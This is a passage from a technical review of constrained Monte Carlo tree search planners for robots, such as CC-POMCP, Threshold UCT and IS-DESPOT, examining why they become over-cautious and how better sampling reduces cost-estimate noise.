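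This can happen without any noise. Suppose the robot knows the exact costs of its two routes, the limit is 0.10, and $\lambda$ starts at 100. The long route then has a penalised value of 6 and the short route 2, so the planner prefers the long one. The long route's cost is 0.09 below the limit, so each simulation lowers $\lambda$ by 0.09 times the step size. The planner switches to the short route once $\lambda$ falls below about 43. If the step size is $1/n$ at the $n$-th simulation, a standard choice in convergence proofs, a million simulations lower $\lambda$ by only 1.3. With a step size of $50/n$, the switch takes about 180,000 simulations. If the search stops before the switch, the robot takes the long route and gets 3 units less reward.

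Large steps also have a drawback, because the first cost estimates come from very few rollouts. With a step size of $50/n$, a collision in the first simulation raises $\lambda$ by 45. Noise can therefore raise $\lambda$, and slow convergence can then keep it high, so it is hard to attribute the resulting caution to either one alone.

When the limit is low, $\lambda$ also tends to fall more slowly than it rises. Its speed depends on the gap between the estimated cost and the limit. No policy can cost less than zero, so the robot's estimated cost can be at most 0.10 below the limit. A risky policy can exceed the limit by much more. A route with a 60% chance of a collision exceeds it by 0.50, and raises $\lambda$ five times as fast as the safest possible route lowers it. If $\lambda$ is equally likely to start too high or too low, a search that stops early is therefore more likely to end with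 it too high.

The permitted range of $\lambda$ can be very wide. Lee and colleagues cap it at

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\tau(1-\gamma)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for one step and $\tau$ is how far below the limit some policy can stay. In the version of Rocksample used to test C-MCTS, rewards run from −100 to 10, and the rover can leave the grid without using its sensor, so $\tau$ is 1 and the cap is 2,200. Useful values are far lower. If a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, collecting it blindly is worth nothing on average, while a perfect measurement raises its value to 5. Unless the measurement also saves a long detour, a $\lambda$ much above 5 makes it not worth its cost. A starting value drawn evenly from the permitted range would almost always be too high.

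The NIPS (2018) reviewer doubted that an approximate search could guarantee the average cost, because solving the penalised problem solves the constrained one only if the planner finds the optimal policy. The same reason applies to caution, since a planner that misses the optimal policy can also end up below the limit with less reward than it could have earned.

The C-MCTS experiments give some support for attributing the caution to the multiplier. Ordinary MCTS, given the best $\lambda$ in advance, earned more reward than CC-POMCP even though it also averaged rollouts.

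### Separate multipliers for separate nodes

*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi et al., 2024) argues that even a well-chosen $\lambda$ can misdirect the search if every node has to share it. In the paper's example, a good plan starts with a cautious action and continues with a bolder one. A high $\lambda$ leads the search to a safe outcome with little reward and a low $\lambda$ leads it to one that breaks the limit, so the search misses the good plan in between with either value.

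The proposed remedy, recursive dual ascent, gives every node its own multiplier. A new node starts with its parent's value. Whenever a simulation passes through the node, the planner compares the estimated cost of the chosen action with the allowance left at that point and raises or lowers the node's multiplier accordingly. The search can then penalise cost heavily at the root and lightly further down.

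They added this to CC-POMCP and to CPOMCPOW, an extension of CC-POMCP to continuous spaces, and tested it on three problems. In Tiger, the agent must open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen first. In LightDark, it starts out unsure of its position and must work it out before going to a goal, while avoiding a costly region. In Spillpoint, it injects carbon dioxide underground and must avoid leaks. They ran each planner 100 times on Tiger and LightDark and ten times on Spillpoint.

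| Problem | Cost limit | Multipliers | Reward | Average cost | Runs above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | one | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Tiger | 0.9 | one per node | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| LightDark | 0.1 | one | 30.31 | 0.092 | 10% |
| LightDark | 0.1 | one per node | 28.00 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Spillpoint | 0 | one | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Spillpoint | 0 | one per node | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

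In LightDark, the best first action is a step of +5, the longest safe step. Local multipliers raised the share of simulations devoted to it from 49% to 63%, and the share of trials in which the planner chose it from 65% to 82%. In Tiger, the single multiplier settled at a low value, so CC-POMCP opened a door immediately. With local multipliers, the agent usually listened first.

Stocco and colleagues count fewer runs above the limit as an improvement. If the limit applies to average cost, however, local multipliers made the planner more conservative in Tiger. CC-POMCP's average cost of 0.66 was already within the limit of 0.9, and local multipliers left two thirds of the allowed cost unused and lowered the reward by 11. In LightDark, they reduced the share of the allowed cost used from 92% to 17%, although the difference in reward is well within the standard errors of about 7.5.

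A planner that can randomise may not need the plan that a single multiplier misses. Suppose the safe outcome earns 2 at no cost, the good plan earns 6 at a cost of 1, and the risky outcome earns 12 at a cost of 2. With a limit of 1, no value of $\lambda$ makes the good plan the best of the three. But tossing a coin between the other two earns an average of 7 at an average cost of 1, which is better than the good plan. Half of the runs would exceed the limit, so this approach would look bad in a count of violations.

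Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that local multipliers can also slow convergence, because each one has to settle separately. They add that their planners still have high variance in costs and returns. Recursive dual ascent improves where the search explores, but these results don't show that it recovers reward lost to caution.

### Passing on the allowance after a move

When CC-POMCP takes an action without tossing a coin, its update of the remaining allowance needs only the action's average immediate cost $\bar c(h,a)$:

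$$\hat c' = \frac{\hat c - \bar c(h,a)}{\gamma} .$$

The outcome of the action does not appear in this formula. The agent gets the same allowance whether the move went well or badly.

Suppose every cost estimate is exact, and the robot finds out only after entering the building whether it is quiet or busy, with both equally likely. In a quiet building the short route has an expected cost of 0.02 and the long route 0.01. In a busy one the costs are 0.16 and 0.12. The rewards are still 10 and 7. Always taking the short route costs 0.09 on average, which is within the limit of 0.10. But CC-POMCP carries the allowance of 0.10 into the busy building, where both routes exceed it. Its multiplier keeps rising there, and the robot takes the long route once the multiplier passes 75. The robot then earns 8.5 on average instead of 10, at an expected cost of 0.07.

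The same rule can also make a planner exceed its limit. Kurečka and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.5 and an action with two equally likely outcomes. After one outcome, the agent always incurs a cost of 1. To stay within the limit, it would have to avoid all cost after the other outcome, but CC-POMCP still allows a cost of 0.5 there, so its expected cost is 0.75. An allowance that doesn't depend on the outcome is too strict after bad luck, which makes the planner over-cautious if it still has a rewarding choice to make. The allowance is too generous after good luck, so the planner exceeds its limit if it can use the excess.

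In the text of their paper, Lee and colleagues describe a better rule, which sets the new allowance to the expected cost at the node the agent actually reached. The planner can look up this cost by following the action and the observation down the tree. In the busy building, the new allowance would be 0.16 for a planner that had found the best policy. However, their published algorithm uses the other rule. Recursive dual ascent also uses that other rule inside the search tree, so a local multiplier can respond to an allowance that is wrong for its node.

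### Costs of actions that the agent would not choose

As the hallway example showed, a node's average cost includes the costs of actions that the search tried only for exploration. The average is too high when those actions are more dangerous than the one the agent would choose. At a new node with four actions, the search has to try each one before it can compare them. If one of them always causes a collision, the average cost after four visits is at least 0.25, although the agent would never take that action. More visits reduce the effect of these exploratory actions on the average, but most nodes deep in the tree get only a few visits.

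One backup rule tried with CPOMCPOW has each node pass up the lowest cost estimate among its actions instead of the cost of the simulated path. This minimum-cost backup assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from that node on.

Across 50 searches on LightDark with a cost limit of 0.1, the estimated costs of three possible first actions were 0.18, 0.32 and 1.15 with the ordinary backup, so none appeared to be within the limit. With the minimum-cost backup, the estimates were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.29, so two actions were within the limit. The planner's choice of first action also changed. Because only the backup rule differed, this is the most direct evidence that the treatment of exploratory actions can make a planner overestimate cost.

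The ordinary estimates also affect the multiplier $\lambda$. When they put every action over the limit, each update raises $\lambda$, whichever action the planner currently ranks highest. The planner then gives less and less weight to reward, even if a rewarding action would in fact stay within the limit.

Minimum-cost backup carries the opposite risk, that of underestimating cost. For the robot's hallway, it always returns 0.01, the cost of the long route, even if the robot then takes the short route for its higher reward and its true cost is 0.08. The planner has combined the reward of one policy with the cost of another. Taking a minimum also favours estimates that are low by chance. If a node has ten actions, each visited 25 times independently with an 8% chance of a collision per visit, the lowest estimate is zero about 73% of the time. Lower estimates can therefore lead to more reward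 or to more violations, depending on what the agent does next.

### Rollouts that behave worse than the agent

Random rollouts often work well in ordinary tree search because the planner only has to rank its actions. If random behaviour after each action lowers all the values by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same. But a cost limit is an absolute number, so overestimating every action's cost by a similar amount can put all the actions over the limit.

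Rocksample(7,8) shows how large this effect could be. Eight of the rover's 13 actions are measurements that cost 1 each. A rollout that chose uniformly among all 13 actions would incur an average cost of 0.62 per step from measurements alone. With a discount factor of 0.95, that adds up to 12.3 if the rover never leaves the grid, compared with a limit of 1. The simple ban in the 2018 experiments, which behaved almost at random, had an average cost of 13.92 on this problem.

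The tree would have to be 49 steps deep before discounting reduced the cost of such a rollout to less than 1. But a rover that heads straight for the right-hand edge leaves the grid after at most seven moves, so the search can simulate the whole plan inside the tree and get a cost of zero. Plans that stay longer to collect rocks would end in a high-cost random rollout, so the planner would tend to make the rover leave early.

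Whether this happened in 2018 depends on the rollout policy. The published algorithm accepts any policy, and one that seldom measured would add little cost. If the rollouts were uniform, the overestimate should be worst on the largest problem, because measurements make up 11 of 16 actions in Rocksample(11,11) and 15 of 20 in Rocksample(15,15). But CC-POMCP used 9% of its allowance on the first and 69% on the second. Rollout bias may have contributed to its caution, but it can't explain that difference by itself.

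### How Threshold UCT works

Threshold UCT (T-UCT), the planner of Kurečka and colleagues, keeps a Pareto curve at every node instead of using a multiplier. The curve gives the best reward available at each level of expected cost. For the robot's two routes, it has corners at a cost of 0.01 with a reward of 7 and at a cost of 0.08 with a reward of 10. The planner can reach points on the line between them by choosing randomly between the routes.

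The planner calculates the curves from the leaves of the tree upwards. If $P(h)$ is the set of corners at node $h$ and $P(h,a)$ the set for action $a$, then

$$P(h) = \text{prune}\Big(\bigcup_a P(h,a)\Big),$$

$$P(h,a) = \text{prune}\Big(\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid h,a)\,\big[\gamma P(has') + (c,r)\big]\Big).$$

Here $has'$ is the node that the planner reaches when action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $c$ and $r$ are the cost and reward of that step. The sum takes one point per outcome, in every possible combination, and weights each point by the probability $p$ of its outcome. The prune operation removes points that are no better than some mixture of the others. If the estimates for a dangerous action are good enough, an action that the planner tried and rejected therefore drops off the curve instead of raising the node's average.

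In the building that may be quiet or busy, the combined curve has three corners. Taking the long route in both cases has a cost of 0.065 and a reward of 7. Switching to the short route only when the building is quiet has a cost of 0.07 and a reward of 8.5. Always taking the short route has a cost of 0.09 and a reward of 10. If the cost limit is 0.08, the planner mixes the last two plans equally, for a reward of 9.25.

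T-UCT mixes the corners just below and just above the current allowance in this way, both for real moves and during the search. If all corners are above the allowance, it takes the action with the lowest cost. If all are below it, it takes the action with the highest reward. During the search, it also adds an exploration bonus that makes rarely tried actions appear lower in cost and higher in reward.

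The new allowance depends on the outcome. With a limit of 0.08, the robot gets 0.02 if the building turns out to be quiet and 0.14 if it is busy, which average 0.08. In the busy building, it uses the 0.14 by tossing a fair coin to choose between routes that cost 0.12 and 0.16. If the limit exceeds what the best plan needs, the planner spreads the surplus over the outcomes, in case its estimates are too low. With a limit of 0.10 and a maximum total cost of 1, the allowances are about 0.03 for the quiet building and 0.17 for the busy one. If no plan meets the limit, the planner subtracts the shortfall from the next allowance.

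Kurečka and colleagues also prevent a high-cost rollout from making a branch appear to exceed the cost limit. When the search adds a leaf, they include a point with zero cost and zero reward in its curve, alongside the rollout's result. This extra point may be too optimistic, however, if some cost beyond the leaf is unavoidable.

If some policy meets the cost limit, T-UCT provably exceeds that limit by at most any chosen $\varepsilon$ once it has enough simulations per move. This guarantee covers only cost, so a planner that always chose the safest action could satisfy it too. The evidence that T-UCT is less conservative comes from experiments.

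### Threshold UCT against CC-POMCP

Kurečka and colleagues compared T-UCT with CC-POMCP and with RAMCP, another planner from 2018. RAMCP searches for reward without regard to cost, then solves a linear programme over the finished tree to find a randomised policy that meets the limit. It therefore depends on data from a search that may have explored safe branches too little.

The tests used two grid tasks and a driving task. In Avoid, a robot collects gold and avoids traps, which may incur a cost of 1 and end the run. In SoftAvoid, each trap incurs a smaller fixed cost and the run continues. Both tasks used 6-by-6 maps with five pieces of gold and 25-by-25 maps with 50. In Manhattan, a vehicle drives between 250 junctions, with travel times based on real traffic data, and can accept or refuse maintenance orders. Completing an order gives a reward of 1, and completing it late also incurs a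 cost of 0.1.

Kurečka and colleagues ran each of the three planners 300 times on every configuration of the small grids (1,144 configurations), the large grids (2,304) and Manhattan (600). The configurations differed in their maps, limits and other settings. The planners shared as much code as possible and used the same exploration constant, which the researchers chose because it worked best for the two older planners.

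The table shows the results at the longest search times, which were 25 milliseconds per move on small grids, 50 on large ones and 500 in Manhattan. "Average within limit" is the share of configurations where the measured average cost was within the limit. "Passed test" is the share that passed the statistical test that allows a leeway of 0.05.

| Task | Planner | Simulations per move | Average within limit | Passed test |
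|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small | T-UCT | 705 | 78% | 87% |
| Avoid, small | CC-POMCP | 2,298 | 59% | 64% |
| SoftAvoid, small | T-UCT | 574 | 96% | 99% |
| SoftAvoid, small | CC-POMCP | 2,117 | 92% | 97% |
| Avoid, large | T-UCT | 1,017 | 76% | 94% |
| Avoid, large | CC-POMCP | 2,634 | 77% | 94% |
| SoftAvoid, large | T-UCT | 1,042 | 81% | 100% |
| SoftAvoid, large | CC-POMCP | 2,587 | 91% | 100% |
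| Manhattan | T-UCT | 387 | 75% | 100% |
| Manhattan | CC-POMCP | 349 | 94% | 100% |

On the small grids, T-UCT found nearly optimal trade-offs, while CC-POMCP met the limit less often and also earned less reward, so caution alone can't explain its low reward there. On the large maps, CC-POMCP was about as safe as T-UCT or safer, but it earned less reward.

The difference was largest in Manhattan, where T-UCT earned up to ten times as much as CC-POMCP, which refused almost all orders. The two planners ran similar numbers of simulations per move, so a much larger sample does not explain T-UCT's advantage. CC-POMCP's average cost was within the limit 94% of the time, against 75% for T-UCT, but this measure favours planners that stay far from the limit. A planner whose true cost is exactly at the limit will have a measured average above the limit about half the time. Rounded to the nearest percent,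 both planners passed the statistical test on 100% of configurations.

T-UCT needs enough search time to keep its cost within the limit. With 10 milliseconds per move on the large Avoid maps, its average cost was within the limit on 49% of configurations, compared with 73% for CC-POMCP. At 50 milliseconds the two were almost equal. After a short search, more of the tree still has the optimistic zero-cost points, which may explain the violations at 10 milliseconds.

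RAMCP had the opposite problem from CC-POMCP. It often earned high rewards when it met the limit, but its average cost was within the limit on only a quarter of the Manhattan configurations. Its update rule could make the expected allowance grow from one move to the next, until the limit no longer restrained the planner.

Kurečka and colleagues attribute CC-POMCP's poor results to the slow convergence of the multiplier $\lambda$ and to updates that sometimes set an allowance no policy can meet. A rough calculation suggests that slow convergence could make the planner refuse orders. An order with a 50% chance of being late has an expected cost of 0.05, so it is worth refusing only when $\lambda$ exceeds 20. The highest cost limit in Manhattan was 0.6, so if the planner's current plan has zero cost and the step size is $1/n$, 349 simulations can lower $\lambda$ by at most 3.9. A search that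 starts with $\lambda$ well above 20 would therefore still refuse the order at the end.

High-cost rollouts could produce the same refusals by pushing $\lambda$ up during the search. The experiments can't distinguish between these causes because they compare complete planners, and T-UCT differs from CC-POMCP in how it searches, updates the allowance, backs up costs and treats new leaves. Testing a version of CC-POMCP with only the allowance rule corrected, or with a good $\lambda$ supplied in advance, would show how much each fault contributes.

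T-UCT also estimates costs differently from CC-POMCP, so the comparison doesn't rule out noise as a cause. CC-POMCP averages the total costs of simulated paths, while T-UCT combines the curves of later nodes using transition probabilities. T-UCT uses the true probabilities when it has them, and otherwise estimates them from all the simulator's samples so far. With either true or estimated probabilities, T-UCT's approach can reduce the random error in a cost estimate for the same number of simulations.

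## The view that better sampling is enough

C-MCTS and Threshold UCT both replace the plain average of rollout costs with something less noisy. A planner can also keep the average and improve how it samples rollouts. This can work without a training phase, and the estimate for a fixed policy can stay unbiased. The spread of the sampled costs also shows how accurate the estimate is. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) stress this last advantage in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, because the formulas that planners often use instead of sampling give a single number with no indication of its error.

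### Importance sampling

Most rollouts of the robot's short route add only zeros to the average. Importance sampling simulates the costly event more often than it really happens and gives each occurrence less weight. If outcome $x$ has true probability $p(x)$ and the planner simulates it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_C = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n C(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

This is unbiased as long as $q$ gives some probability to every costly outcome that can really occur. The planner must also know the ratio $p/q$ for each outcome it simulates.

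Suppose the planner simulates collisions on the short route 40% of the time instead of 8%. Each collision then has a weight of $0.08/0.40 = 0.2$. The average is still $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, but the variance of one rollout falls from 0.0736 to $0.2^2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.0096$. About 65 rollouts now give an estimate as precise as 500 did before.

Taking more rollouts recovers reward for a planner with a safety margin. With 100 rollouts, the 95% margin shrinks from 0.045 to 0.016, which is less than the 0.02 gap between the short route's cost and the limit. The route then passes in about 62% of searches instead of 30%, and the average loss per journey falls from 2.1 to 1.1.

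The gain is much larger for rare, severe costs. If the route has a 0.08% chance of an accident that costs 100, simulating the accident in 40% of rollouts gives it a weight of 0.002 and a weighted cost of 0.2. The variance is again 0.0096, so reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes 96 rollouts instead of about 80,000.

In theory, the variance is lowest when $q$ is proportional to $p$ times the size of the cost. Here that means simulating a collision in every rollout with a weight of 0.08, which gives exactly the right answer each time. But the planner would need to know the value it is trying to estimate in order to set that weight.

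A badly chosen $q$ makes the estimate worse. Suppose the short route has a 4% chance of a collision with a person and a 4% chance of one with a cart. A designer who thinks only of people raises their simulated probability to 40% and lets the cart probability fall to 1%. Each collision with a person then counts as 0.1 and each collision with a cart as 4, and the variance is 0.158, more than twice that of ordinary sampling. In 37% of searches with 100 rollouts, no cart appears. The estimate is then about 0.04, half the true cost, but its apparent standard error is only 0.005, so a safety margin based on the sampled spread would not reveal the error.

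Long rollouts add another difficulty, because the weights of successive steps multiply. If the ratio can reach 1.5 at each step, the largest possible weight is 58 after 10 steps and about 3,300 after 20.

### Importance sampling in a search tree

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, added importance sampling to DESPOT, a tree search planner for problems with imperfect observation, and called the result IS-DESPOT. DESPOT draws a fixed number $K$ of scenarios (*DESPOT*, 2016). Each scenario is a sequence of random numbers that settles every chance event in advance, so within it a given series of actions always leads to the same result. IS-DESPOT draws more of the scenarios that matter and reweights them. Luo and colleagues proved an error bound that grows with the largest possible weight divided by $K$.

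They also worked out the best distribution for starting states. A simulation from state $s$ has a random total value $v$, so a state deserves more samples if its mean value is large or if its outcomes vary a lot:

$$q(s) \;\propto\; p(s)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v\mid s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v\mid s)} .$$

Their simplest test has two doors. A tiger has only a 1% chance of being behind the right-hand door, but opening that door when it is there carries a penalty of 10,000. An ordinary sample of 32 scenarios has a 72% chance of including none with the tiger on the right. The formula raises the probability of sampling the tiger on the right from 1% to 60%. IS-DESPOT was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT did not reach that level with 500.

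The next table shows average total discounted rewards on five tasks, with one second of planning per step. "Normalised" means the planner divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples, which introduces a small bias but often reduces the variance.

| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with a rare penalty | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
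| Mine clearing | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| Rocksample(15,15) | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

Importance sampling helped most where a rare event had a severe penalty. Rocksample has no such event, and importance sampling made almost no difference there, so it probably could not make CC-POMCP much less cautious on that problem.

Choosing $q$ by hand is hard. In Pocman, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player, Luo and colleagues first raised the probability of a chase by the same amount at every distance, which seemed sensible because being caught is rare and costly. This scored 317.02, no better than DESPOT. A distribution learned from data, in which the increase depended on the ghost's distance, scored 326.92. With a learned $q$, the method also has a training phase, which took 50,000 offline simulations for each task and used a few features chosen by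 hand, such as the distance to the nearest ghost.

Luo and colleagues also drove a small autonomous vehicle among pedestrians on a university plaza. In one staged scene, a pedestrian seemed to be heading for a shop and then turned towards a garage. DESPOT had sampled almost no scenarios with that turn, so the vehicle accelerated and had to make an emergency stop. With IS-DESPOT, the vehicle held its speed, then slowed down in time. In 15,000 simulated trials of each planner, IS-DESPOT's collision rate was nearly four times lower than DESPOT's, and its travel time was about the same.

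In the staged scene, ordinary sampling led the planner to take too much risk because the samples missed the danger. Better sampling can therefore prevent bad decisions without recovering any reward lost to caution.

### Learning which dangers to simulate

Danesh, Cai and Hsu (2022), in *LEADER*, trained a neural network to choose the sampling distribution as the traffic changes. For each of 20 nearby road users, the network sets how often the planner simulates each possible route. During training, the network learns to lower the planner's estimated value while the planner searches for ways to raise it.

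Correct weights leave the average estimate for a fixed policy unchanged, but the network can still lower the value because the planner picks the policy with the highest estimate. That estimate tends to be too high when the estimates are noisy, and a distribution that covers the dangers better reduces the excess.

Across 400 test runs in simulated traffic in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Swindon, LEADER had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.014 for a version of DESPOT that sampled all routes equally often. It also travelled 13% farther. However, sampling all routes equally is also artificial, and this test did not compare LEADER with sampling at the natural probabilities. LEADER also needed about 19 hours of training to outperform the best of the other planners.

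Because LEADER changes only the probabilities of the drivers' intentions at the start of a rollout, its weights don't grow with the rollout's length. They can still multiply across road users. With 20 road users and a ratio of up to 1.5 for each, the largest weight is again about 3,300.

### Control variates

A planner can also correct an average for luck that it is able to measure. Suppose the building is crowded half the time, and the short route has a 15% chance of a collision when it is crowded and 1% when it isn't. If 60 of 100 rollouts happen to be crowded, the estimated cost is probably too high. A control variate is a quantity $h$, here 1 for a crowded rollout and 0 otherwise, whose true mean $\theta$ is known. The corrected estimate is

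$$\hat V_\beta = \hat V_C - \beta\,(\bar h - \theta),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over the rollouts. The best $\beta$ is the covariance of cost and $h$ divided by the variance of $h$, which is 0.14 in this case. A raw estimate of 0.09 then becomes $0.09 - 0.14 \times 0.1 = 0.076$. In practice the planner estimates $\beta$ from the same rollouts, which adds a bias that is negligible in large samples.

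With the best $\beta$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and the cost. Crowding has a correlation of only 0.26 with collisions, so the variance falls by 7%. Most of the randomness is in whether a collision happens once the robot is in the crowd. Janson and colleagues found a much better control variate for robot paths. They replaced nearby obstacles with flat boundaries and counted how often a simulated path crossed one, since the expected number of crossings is easy to calculate. This count had a correlation of about 0.8 with real collisions, which cuts the variance to 36% of its original value. A trained cost critic could serve the same purpose if the planner knew its mean.

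When the planner knows the collision probability in each situation, it can simulate only whether the building is crowded and average the corresponding probabilities, 0.15 and 0.01, instead of simulating collisions. This reduces the variance of one rollout by a factor of 15, to 0.0049. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) uses this idea for a mobile robot. It samples positions for the moving obstacles, but weights each one by a calculated probability that the robot is there, instead of recording a hit or a miss.

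### Common random numbers and repeated particles

To compare two plans, a planner can run both under the same random events. The variance of the difference between their costs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(C_1 - C_2) = \mathrm{Var}(C_1) + \mathrm{Var}(C_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(C_1,C_2),$$

so it falls when the same events hurt both plans. Suppose two similar routes have collision probabilities of 0.08 and 0.07. With independent rollouts, the difference has a variance of 0.139. If one random number decides both outcomes, so that every collision on the safer route is also a collision on the other, the variance is 0.0099, or 14 times lower. DESPOT has this advantage built in, because it tries every policy on the same scenarios.

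This only partly solves the problem for a planner with a cost limit. The planner can rank two plans correctly while both appear to exceed the limit, as can happen when TD predictions share an error. In CC-POMCP, the penalised values would become easier to rank, but the update of $\lambda$ would still use a noisy estimate of the distance from the limit.

Haggenmiller and Olson (2022), in *Monte-Carlo Policy-Tree Decision Making*, used a related technique in a tree search. In some starting situations every action goes badly, so an action that happens to be simulated in one looks worse than it is. Their planner therefore reuses its sampled situations, called belief particles, each of which might specify the hidden intentions of all nearby drivers. After choosing which first action to simulate next, it picks the highest-cost particle not yet tried with that action. Early in the search, this preference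 could make an action's average cost too high, which would matter more under an absolute limit than when comparing actions.

They tested this on an artificial tree with five choices at each of four levels. Repeating particles reduced regret, the expected cost of not choosing the best action, by up to about 10%. The benefit lasted through at least 256 simulations and faded at around 1,024, when unlucky samples had already averaged out.

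Their other improvement, marginal action cost, records the cost of each step separately. The estimate for a node is

$$\bar c(h) = \bar m(h) + \min_{h'} \bar c(h'),$$

where $\bar m(h)$ is the average cost of the step into the node and $h'$ ranges over the nodes that follow it. Suppose 100 rollouts pass through a hallway, four of them have a collision there, and half continue through each of two harmless doors. If three of the four collisions happened before the left door and one before the right, ordinary averages give the doors costs of 0.06 and 0.02. Marginal action cost assigns 0.04 to the hallway and zero to both doors. All 100 rollouts then contribute to the estimate for the shared part of the plan.

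The minimum makes sense here because Haggenmiller and Olson put safety and progress into one cost. If safety had its own limit, the minimum could underestimate cost, as the minimum-cost backup can.

They then simulated a car on a two-lane road with 13 other vehicles, using 16,384 runs of 30 seconds for each method. Both improvements lowered the total cost. With similar computing time, the planner also had a lower total cost than two earlier planners, mostly because it kept closer to the target speed, with no loss of safety. This would be expected if noise had been making the car too hesitant. But the planners also searched differently, and safety was a penalty in the total cost rather than a constraint.

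### Sampling instead of analytic bounds

Sampling is sometimes the less cautious option. Many robot planners avoid simulation by calculating the probability of a collision at points along a path and adding the results. The sum can't be lower than the true probability of a collision at one or more of those points, but it can be far higher, because a robot that has drifted towards a wall is in danger at many points in a row. With 100 points and a 0.2% risk at each, the sum is 20%. But if the same 1% of journeys account for most of the danger at every point, the true risk may be near 1%.

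Janson and colleagues found errors of this size on a test path with a true collision probability of 1%. Adding the collision probabilities at each point gave an estimate of 23%, and multiplying the chances of avoiding a collision at each point gave 20%. As the points are spaced more closely, the first estimate goes to infinity and the second to 100%, whatever the true risk.

Their planner, Monte Carlo Motion Planning, simulates whole journeys instead. It first enlarges the obstacles, finds the best path around them and estimates that path's collision probability. If the path is safer than required, the planner shrinks the obstacles, and otherwise it enlarges them. It repeats this until the risk matches the limit. To reduce the number of simulations, it combines the control variate described above with importance sampling that pushes the simulated robot towards nearby obstacles. A complete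 run used about 1,700 to 3,000 simulated journeys on average. Ordinary sampling would need about 38,000 to estimate a single 1% risk to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence.

Removing excess caution doesn't always help much. Janson and colleagues modelled the robot's errors with a normal distribution, whose tails are so thin that a little extra distance from an obstacle makes a path much safer. A planner that overestimates risk many times over may therefore choose a path only slightly longer than necessary. The loss is large when the extra distance makes a gap too narrow to use, which forces the robot onto another route or leaves it with none.

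Recent work has made estimating collision risk by sampling fast enough for robots moving among people. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) builds on model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates hundreds of candidate trajectories and averages their controls, giving more weight to the better ones. With 400 candidates and 20 time steps, the planner must estimate 8,000 collision probabilities for every decision. It draws one set of random positions per time step, calculates how likely pedestrians are to be at each position, and uses the same set for all candidates.

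Trevisan and colleagues report that earlier planners with limits on collision probability ran at much less risk than the limit allowed. Their own planner's sampled estimate wrongly put a risk below the threshold less than 2% of the time, compared with an analytic solution. The planner heavily penalises candidate plans above the threshold, but the average of the remaining candidates can still exceed it. When there are several pedestrians, it also takes a formula meant for combining probabilities and applies it to probability densities, which leaves an error that more samples can't remove.

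Other recent planners reduce caution without sampling. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) reports that summing risks hinders overtaking in car racing, and replaces the sum with a more accurate numerical integral. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) avoids Monte Carlo because it needs many samples and gives a different answer for each set of samples. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) uses a proven upper bound on a robot arm's collision probability over its whole planning horizon. This bound is a stronger guarantee than the confidence interval that sampling provides, but it may again be higher than the true risk.

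### Limits of better sampling

Time is the most obvious limit. Monte Carlo Motion Planning took around 5 to 10 seconds on a single processor in 2015, while the vehicle on the university plaza chose its speed three times a second. Simulations can run in parallel, and good sampling saves a lot of time. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) extended the approach to non-linear problems and measured a collision probability of 0.4% for a single 13-second trajectory in under two seconds. However, a tree search has to compare many trajectories.

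No sampling method can reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out, such as the wind in Safe Gridworld. Importance sampling can draw a rare gust more often, but an event with zero probability in the simulator gets a weight of zero however often the planner samples it. Importance sampling also can't correct a probability that the simulator sets too low, because the weights restore the simulator's value.

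In a tree search, the right distribution also changes as the search proceeds. Janson and colleagues could tailor theirs to one path at a time and to a simple model of the robot's motion, and they note that no general recipe exists for choosing $q$ or $h$. A tree search evaluates many policies at once, and each has its own dangers. Luo and colleagues proved that a distribution designed for one policy also works for a similar one. If the squared mean and the variance of the outcomes are at most 10% larger from every state, the variance of the estimate is also at most 10% larger, apart from a term that shrinks as $K$ grows. They argue that the search soon narrows to a few similar policies. Early on, however, the search may still be comparing a route past people with a route past carts, and samples chosen for one give little information about the other.

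## Whether noise in the cost estimate makes a planner cautious

Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that earlier planners are cautious because their Monte Carlo cost estimates have high variance, but variance alone doesn't bias an estimate up or down. In the earlier examples with 100 rollouts and no safety margin, the robot wrongly rejects its short route in about 18% of searches and wrongly accepts a route with a true cost of 0.12 in about a third. Noise makes the robot cautious overall only if the wrong rejections outweigh the wrong acceptances.

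### Errors in both directions

If the robot has only its short and long routes, the only error it can make is to wrongly reject the short route. It does this in 18% of searches and takes the long route instead, which lowers its average reward by about 0.5 and its expected cost to 0.068. Noise can therefore make the planner somewhat cautious even without a margin.

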